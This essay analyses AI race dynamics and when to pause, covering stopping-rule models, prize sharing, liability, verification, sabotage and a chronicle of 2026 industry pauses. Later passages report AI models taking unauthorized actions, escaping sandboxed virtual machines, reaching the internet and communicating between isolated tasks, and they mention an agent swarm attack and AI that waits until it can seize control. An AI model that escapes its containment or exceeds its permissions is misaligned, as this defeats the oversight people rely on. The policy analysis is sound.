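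The project's scientists did take one catastrophic risk seriously. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon indicated that it could not, because the burning gas would lose heat faster than the reaction produced it. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later maintained that ignition had never been a real possibility.

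This danger would have been the same whoever set off the bomb, so a and b were equal and there was no saviour premium. Fear of Germany could justify running the risk only if a Nazi victory was nearly as bad as the end of the world, which Compton denied. The check took the project almost no time, so although it shows that people in a race will take a quick precaution, it isn't evidence that they would have accepted a long delay.

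Compton's limit is far stricter than any that AI developers follow. The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power from AI at 5 percent, more than ten thousand times Compton's limit. Even good physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. They at least had a well-tested theory. AI developers have no theory that predicts which goals a system will acquire in training, so they can't yet do the kind of calculation that reassured Compton.

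## Reasons to hurry or wait that do not depend on a rival

A developer of transformative AI with no rivals could take as long over safety as it liked, but it might still have reasons to hurry. While it waited, a nuclear war or an engineered plague could destroy civilisation, and people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates over time. Every century without a defence against asteroids, for example, adds another chance of a large impact. A step risk comes from making a transition, so humanity faces it once, no matter how long it waits first. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk. If the transition goes well, the superintelligence could end many state risks. Waiting therefore adds state risk, but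 it lowers the step risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

### Which dangerous technology should come first

Other technologies, such as synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology, may bring their own step risks. The book argues for getting AI first because a safe superintelligence could help humanity through the later transitions. If AI came last, humanity would have to survive all the others without its help and then face the AI transition.

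*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) puts the combined risk from these other technologies at about 8 percent this century, using figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Suppose that AI carries a 20 percent risk and that a safe AI would remove the other 8 percent. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If it comes last, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.92, or 26.4 percent. Developing AI first therefore lowers the total risk by 6.4 percentage points, so hurrying makes sense only if it adds less than that to AI's own risk.

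McAleese doubts that it would, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. The book itself recommends "differential technological development", which avoids this problem by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A government that delayed risky work in synthetic biology could get the same order of arrival without hurrying AI.

The case for building AI first also depends on AI progress not bringing the other dangers closer. But AI well short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons long before any AI can stop them, so hurrying could bring forward a threat it was meant to prevent.

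### A rule for when to stop waiting

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of deploying AI now with the risk of waiting. Let p be the chance that deploying now ends in catastrophe, and h the chance that something else destroys humanity in a given year. Waiting a year improves the chance of a safe transition, 1 − p, but humanity benefits only if it survives the year. The developer should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in 1 − p is larger than h.

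If p falls from 20 to 18 percent in a year, the chance of a safe transition rises from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. Waiting that year is worthwhile unless the background risk exceeds about 2.5 percent.

The gain shrinks as the danger does. If safety work lowers the risk at a constant rate r, then p falls by rp a year and the proportional gain is rp/(1 − p). Setting this equal to h and solving for p gives the risk at which the developer should stop waiting:

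p = h / (h + r)

The table applies this rule to a step risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year (r ≈ 0.105). Deploying immediately would give humanity an 80 percent chance of survival.

| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Step risk at deployment | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 0.03% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
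| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2.5% | 5 months | 19% | 80% |

How long to wait depends as much on the pace of safety research as on the background risk. If the step risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the best wait would grow to about 79 years at a background risk of 0.1 percent, but at a background risk of 1 percent the developer should not wait at all. If the step risk halved every year, seven years would be enough at a background risk of 0.1 percent. If safety research stopped making progress, waiting would be pointless. Even a very dangerous AI would then offer a better chance of survival, because a constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain.

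The rule can also end the wait too early. It depends only on the next year's gain, so it leaves out a breakthrough that would come after several years of slow progress.

The first row of the table uses McAleese's estimate of all state risks combined, including asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk, and that each year of research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. This yearly reduction is about 300 times the yearly state risk, so if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could reasonably wait for centuries.

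New technologies add to the background risk. Spread evenly over a century, an 8 percent risk comes to a little under 0.1 percent a year, which is close to the second row. Whether to wait depends on how much each risk changes during a year of waiting, so it is misleading to compare the totals, as McAleese does in suggesting that speeding up AI might be right if the other step risks add up to more than AI's. Even if the other technologies carried a 20 percent risk over the century, as large as AI's in the example, they would add only about 0.2 percent a year, less than a tenth of the reduction in AI's risk from the first year of safety work.

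These figures are rough guesses, and the background risk might be much higher. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of another civilisation, so something must almost always stop life from spreading through space. A runaway AI probably isn't the obstacle, because it would spread as visibly as its makers would have. If the obstacle lies in our future, it is probably some other danger that strikes before superintelligence arrives. But the obstacle may lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, and an AI could also destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore weak evidence that the background risk over the next thirty years is high.

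A developer may also use the wrong background risk and so deploy too early, even without rivals. Binder points out that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy at a step risk of almost 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the step risk was below 1 percent.

### What growth and longer lives are worth

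A safe AI could make people far richer and healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for these benefits.

In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The 10 percent growth outweighs that loss, so people should use the AI. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent, and they should switch it off immediately.

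People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk. When this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk of extinction.

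Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk, taken when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| What AI provides | Logarithmic utility (approximately) | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to 29 percent, because people are then risking their lives for longer ones (200 years on average instead of 100), and these gains do not level off as the gains from wealth do. The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on medicine.

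But people in this model must adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that delaying may be better while safety work can still lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model. An error in the original code made it return a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. Corrected code, released in August 2025, showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

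### Waiting when people are dying

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most developed case for moving quickly, considering only the interests of people now alive. It compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

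Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

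The 97 percent figure is striking, but it compares launching now with never launching. A patient who could wait for a better surgeon would want to know how fast surgery was improving. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answer follows almost the same stopping rule as before, with the death rate of individuals in place of the risk of extinction. Superintelligence should arrive when its risk has fallen to

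p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without it (1/40) and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, this gives a threshold of about 19 percent. A risk of 20 percent therefore justifies a wait of only 8.1 months, and a risk of 50 percent a wait of 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the first of these waits grows to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less.

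The short wait depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people, or about 200 million, die every year. The actual figure is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are too young to die soon, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the best wait at a 20 percent risk rises from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population would age during the wait.

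The best time to launch also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately if the risk is below about 48 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should move faster.

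Medicine could improve before superintelligence arrives, though. If existing AI helped researchers slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer to launch superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, cutting the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years might justify waiting 50 years. But Bostrom doesn't expect such a cut soon, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials.

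### People alive now and people not yet born

If future generations count, the main harm of a catastrophe is that they will never live. Deaths during a delay are still terrible, but they don't prevent later generations from existing. The harm from each year of waiting is then mostly the risk that humanity dies out in the meantime. The next table shows how much this changes the best length of time to wait when the step risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

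| What counts as the cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Death of someone with ten years left | 10% | None |

Jones found that giving more weight to the future doesn't always make people more cautious. At a risk aversion of 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. This increase also results from treating the choice as now or never. If humanity could get the same long lives from a safer AI built 30 years later, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay, so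 their interests are a reason to build such an AI eventually but not to hurry.

Several readers objected to leaving these generations out. One comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another says that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which counting only their own years of life leaves out. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

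Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a more complex moral view and does not endorse that part alone. In 2003 he had shown that, counting future people as well, even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely. Governments usually care much more about living citizens than about distant generations, so a calculation that counts only living people may come closer to how they decide. But many living people would give up some of their own chances to improve their children's, so a calculation that ignores this is a poor guide even to what living people want.

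### The overhang argument

Some people oppose a pause because they think it would make later progress more abrupt. If developers stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, they could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. This unused capacity is called an overhang. Bostrom includes overhang in a long list of ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

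If the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, the first run after a two-year pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it. Developers would have reached that size by the same date without the pause, so pausing wouldn't make AI more powerful at any given time than it would otherwise have been. The world would gain two years of safety work before the larger model arrives, but lose the experience of the models in between. If those two years lower the risk from 20 to 16.2 percent, the sudden leap would have to add 3.8 percentage points to cancel the benefit.

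It could add that much if researchers can learn to control a powerful system only by working with slightly weaker ones. A developer without rivals could avoid most of this loss by resuming in small steps, since nobody would force it to use all the new chips at once. The leap is a larger problem for companies that would race each other as soon as a pause ended.

A pause would itself affect the size of the overhang. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, so a long pause should reduce their orders, although they would still need chips to run existing models. McAleese would rather slow hardware progress too, but expects chipmakers to resist, and suggests limiting access to large amounts of hardware as more feasible. The opposite remedy is for well-funded laboratories to buy hardware as fast as possible, so that they reach superintelligence before smaller groups can afford it.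 McAleese warns that this could easily increase the total risk by leaving less time for safety research.

Slowing the growth of computing power would not be enough if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, because researchers can find these during a pause. METR found that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and China lags by years in chips but only by months in models. Both findings suggest that research matters a great deal, but neither cleanly separates algorithms from computing power, partly because Chinese developers also use foreign chips. If algorithms matter most, a pause has to cover research on making AI more powerful as well as large training runs. A lone developer could pause that research by moving its researchers to safety work.

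The overhang is a stronger objection to waiting for decades. Chips would keep getting cheaper, until a small group could build superintelligence on ordinary hardware and the developer would no longer be alone. The 29-year wait in the tables is therefore realistic only if someone can control hardware for that long. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they provide little evidence about either version of the argument.

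### How much speed these reasons can justify

At a step risk of 20 percent, a developer without rivals should wait in almost all these cases, though the wait could be months or decades. The cases differ more when the risk is lower. At 5 percent, the median in the survey of AI researchers, a developer that counts only living people should deploy at once, while one that counts future generations should wait about 16 more years. But the researchers probably factored in safety work they expect before AI arrives, so the risk of deploying a superintelligence today would be higher than 5 percent.

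The developer would also have to know its own risk quite precisely. Bostrom models safety tests that can distinguish a clearly terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A developer that counts living people and uses Bostrom's death rate would launch immediately at 10 percent but wait at 20.

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the ability to build AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. Researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors, so safety should improve faster during a pause at that stage. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year during the five years before AGI. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and then by 25 percent over the next year.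 If the risk starts at 20 percent, the four possible plans lead to these risks at deployment.

| | No pause after reaching AGI | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI immediately | 20% | 10.5% |
| Take five years to reach AGI | 15.5% | 8.1% |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause, because people who would have died during a five-year delay may live to benefit. For someone who values future generations, the delay is well worth it because it lowers the final risk by 2.4 percentage points, while a background risk of 0.1 percent a year adds only about half a point.

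Both standpoints favour the pause, which cuts the risk roughly in half. But a developer that hurries to AGI is relying on being able to pause there. Without rivals, it could pause whenever it liked. Bostrom notes that there is less room to pause in a highly competitive field. A developer that hurried and then could not pause would deploy at a 20 percent risk, the worst result in the table.

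## Agreements to slow down: what could hold them together and what was tried in 2026

A developer with close rivals can pause for long without falling behind only if they pause too. An agreement could arrange that, but it will last only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The winner could promise the loser a share of the prize, or the law could make a reckless developer pay for the danger it creates. Inspectors could check that everyone is holding back. States could threaten to sabotage any project that races ahead, or offer a rival something it wants, such as advanced chips, in return for restraint. In 2026 the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and sometimes slowed down themselves, though very few of these measures were in place.

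### Sharing the prize

Sharing the gains from AGI makes losing the race less bad if no catastrophe follows. In Tan's model, where two players can each deploy AGI, sharing raises S, the loser's share of the value V. The table applies Tan's formulas to the earlier example, with an investment (I) of 1, a catastrophe risk (p) of 20 percent, and harm (D) of 10 to each player if a catastrophe occurs.

| Loser's share | V at which fear of the rival leads a player to deploy | V at which it would deploy if the rival could not |
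|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 30% | 3.13 | 5.36 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |

At 40 percent the two values meet, and neither player has a reason to deploy early just to avoid being second. Setting the two thresholds equal and solving for S gives the share needed in other cases:

S = pD / (I + 2pD)

This share is always below one half and rises with the loss from a catastrophe, reaching 49 percent when D is 100. With exactly this share, each player also deploys at the same point as a planner who counts both players' losses.

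A smaller transfer can be enough if the aim is only to make mutual restraint possible. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI gets 10 and the other gets 4. A country that accelerates alone gains 1.8, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma if the added danger from accelerating lowers each country's payoff by 1. If the winner hands over 1.4 of its 10 units, the gain falls to 0.96, which is less than the added danger. The countries are then in a trust game, where each does better to hold back as long as the other does too.

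Companies could share the gains through what Tan calls windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of any enormous profits. However, the winner pays only after it has won. If winning gives it a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force it to pay, so the promise is least credible when the incentive to race is strongest. If both sides see only an even chance that the winner will keep its word, it would have to promise 80 percent of the prize for the loser to expect 40 percent. Rivals could avoid some of this problem by sharing in advance, for instance by owning stock in one another. Governments would find that harder, since a defeated state would worry about its independence as well as its income.

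### Making the reckless developer pay

A shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone in Tan's basic model, because each player suffers it whoever deploys. A penalty that only the deploying player owes does not cancel in this way. If that player must pay L after a catastrophe and the loser gets no share of the prize, the point at which fear of the rival leads it to deploy rises to

(I + pL) / (1 − p)

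Tan concludes that the liability has to reach 2D, the total harm to the two players. In the example, each player then waits until V is 6.25, the same as with a 40 percent share. A court that also counted the harm to everyone else would have to set the penalty far higher.

The main difficulty with Tan's liability is collecting it. There would be no court after an extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can't pay more than it owns. Requiring a deposit before deployment would help less than it seems, because a company destroyed in an extinction would be no worse off for losing its deposit too. A fee charged whether or not anything goes wrong would affect the company's decision. To have the same effect as the liability, the fee would have to equal the risk multiplied by 2D, or 4 units in the example. Regulators would therefore need a decent estimate of the risk, and would have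 to lower the fee for safer systems to give developers a reason to improve safety.

Tan answers that a developer can't tell in advance whether a badly controlled AI would cause a limited disaster or kill everyone, since both come from the same failure to give it the right goals. A company that wants to avoid paying for a limited disaster must therefore take precautions that also make extinction less likely. This is a good argument for faults that appear early, but it is much weaker for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, because such an AI might never cause a smaller disaster for the company to pay for.

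The liability now under discussion is milder than Tan's. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability intact, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei thinks liability alone can't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees. Under such a rule, a company that took every customary precaution might owe nothing for having raced. The rule would also do little to restrain states, since no American court can make the Chinese government pay for a catastrophe.

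### Checking that rivals hold back

Verification affects what each side believes about the other, and how long a country that cheats can race before its rival responds. We can calculate the second effect using the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, in which both countries accelerate for good once either is caught accelerating. Suppose again that the added danger reduces a country's payoff by 1, and that accelerating alone adds 1.8 if AGI arrives before the rival notices. A country then benefits from cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is above about 56 percent. The table shows how slowly inspectors could work without the agreement breaking down.

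| Chance that AGI arrives in a given month | Longest time cheating can go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 40 months |
| 10% | 7 months |
| 25% | 2 months |
| 50% | 1 month |

Poor inspection is good enough while AGI is distant, but inspectors who report every three months would be too slow when it is close. Tan similarly concludes that verification slows the race during development but makes its last stage unstable. At that stage, two rivals kept level by an agreement each need only a short burst of effort to win, and each knows from the inspections that the other is just as close.

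Tan suggests also sharing the prize, to remove the temptation to sprint. With the transfer of 1.4 units described above, the added danger would outweigh the benefit of a successful sprint, so neither country would gain by sprinting even if it were sure nobody would notice.

The main proposal for companies is to have inspectors work inside them, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

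Inspectors still need an agreed response to what they find. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four versions of a scheme for pausing after dangerous test results. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The third version would best protect a careful company, because a rival that failed a test would have to pause too.

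People also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would let governments block a model whose safety has not kept up with its abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap's advantage is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether an AI is hiding its goals. But a cap would not slow researchers who found a way to do more with the same chips, and it would not work on a secret project that inspectors never visit.

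### Threatening to sabotage a project

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a standing policy of threatening sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat lowers the chance that a racing state finishes first.

A threat of sabotage can deter racing even if the sabotage would probably fail. In the first table of payoffs, where a racing winner runs a 10 percent risk, racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.82 and holding back is worth 0.75. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave the racing state certain to lose safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing is then the worse choice if the sabotage has more than about a 22 percent chance of success.

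But the rival must be willing to carry out the threat, and the attack might start a war. Under the same assumptions, doing nothing while the other side races is worth 0.56. An attack with a 22 percent chance of success raises that to about 0.66, if a successful saboteur then finishes first safely and an unsuccessful one is no worse off than before. The attack isn't worth attempting if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophic war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival would take that chance, and a government that shares their doubt will ignore the threat.

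A government that takes the threat of sabotage seriously might hide its data centres underground, which would make inspection harder, or hurry to finish before the attack comes. The attacker must also know when a project has gone too far. Training a superintelligence may look much like training the next commercial model, so the attacker could sabotage harmless projects or fail to stop a dangerous one.

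### Trading chips for restraint

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and could offer to relax those restrictions in exchange for a slower pace. That would make mutual restraint more valuable to China without reducing the value of winning. In the first table, a country gains 0.07 by racing while its rival holds back. A concession worth more than 0.07 that lasts only while both sides hold back would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

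The weakness is that a country also needs chips to race. A government can stop future shipments if the other side cheats, but it can't take back chips it has already delivered. Renting out computing power in foreign data centres would be safer, because the owner can cut off access at once. For the same reason, China might not accept this as a substitute for its own chips.

A trade would also reduce the American lead, which many people who want to slow down think makes slowing down possible. Amodei therefore keeps the two subjects apart, proposing to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This protects the lead but gives China less reason to agree, because Beijing might see a pause that leaves China permanently behind as losing the race more slowly.

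Lifland would have the United States begin with a different concession, pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American developers would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China. An opening pause could persuade a rival in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage of it.

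### From January to September

At the start of 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that stopping would achieve little because others would carry on. Semafor summarised his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay also describes the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. In a trust game, the belief that rivals will never slow down is also self-fulfilling, because players who hold it have no reason to slow down themselves.

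By June, Anthropic's position had shifted. Its report on AI that builds AI said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic conceded one company could pause more easily than many, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. Anthropic said a useful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories and rules for what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it.

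OpenAI had published its own report the day before, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules. Anthropic was thus waiting for its competitors and OpenAI was waiting for the government, so neither had committed to going first.

Two days before Anthropic's report, President Trump issued an executive order on the most powerful AI models, but it did not require developers to slow down. Internet Governance Project (2026), a critic of what it called a "quasi-doomer revival", reports that the order told federal agencies to devise a secret test for identifying these models. Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and reviewing a finished model does not limit how quickly its developer trains the next one.

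*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down, but did not promise a slowdown. Its signatories included not only junior staff but also Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Two of the comments that signatories added raise standard ideas from the study of trust games. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each researcher might have privately favoured a slower pace while believing that the others did not, and a public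 list of names makes that mistaken belief harder to sustain.

The first delays came in August and followed safety problems rather than the statement. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was slowing work on its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

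Anthropic had also slowed some of its training, but this became public only on 1 September. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

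### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his September essay, Amodei went beyond asking for an option to slow down and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, though not stop training them. One reason was that AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

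Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If this is right, a month of delay now would reduce risk more than it would have in 2023, which makes restraint more worthwhile even if the danger and the rivals are unchanged.

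The plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

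Sam Altman and Elon Musk replied favourably, as Karpf notes, and Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind also endorsed a slower pace. Governments did less, though later in September President Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei's second essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

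A hotline could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to make restraint safer for either side, because neither could use it to check whether the other was training a more powerful system.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that engineers write in aviation and nuclear power, though the company called this an aspiration.

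OpenAI was then still in its 11-day training pause. Radar Digital reported that experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and tests into an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (computers simulated in software), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

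In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve the next generation.

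Anthropic adopted a shorter version of this rule on its own and announced several other delays. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The table lists the training delays of 2026 and the new waiting period.

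| When | Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
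| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days |

### How much the delays slowed progress

Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so starting one training run late sets it back by much less than six weeks.

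The waiting period matters more in this model because it interrupts the loop in which AI builds better AI. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on how much of the acceleration comes from using the newest AI model, which nobody knows precisely.

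Measurements don't yet show a slowdown. But METR's November findings came before Anthropic's latest delay could have had much effect, and nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the earlier pauses.

The delay may still have made Anthropic's AI safer. According to The Straits Times, it freed people to work on security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The company reduced risk somewhat while giving up very little win probability. That is a good trade, but restraint is easiest to choose when it requires giving up so little, so the delay is little evidence of how the company would act if it had to give up much more.

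### What the companies may have been doing

The hopeful interpretation of 2026 is that the companies were in a trust game and had begun to leave the bad equilibrium. Declarations can matter in such a game. In the earlier table with a 30 percent risk from racing, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. A declaration that raised its estimate from 25 to 40 percent would change its decision from racing to holding back.

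But a company that secretly intended to race would make the same declaration, because in that table a racer also does better if its rival is careful. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. The September endorsements were close to cheap talk, so they are weak evidence of what any of the companies planned to do.

Delays are better evidence, and they are stronger evidence the more they reduce a company's chance of winning. Gan estimates that a month's delay lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points for one of three evenly matched companies. By that estimate, Anthropic's late start lowered its chance by more than two points if it lost six weeks, but by less than a fifth of a point if Lifland is right that it lost two or three days. A company bent on winning could easily accept the smaller loss to improve its reputation.

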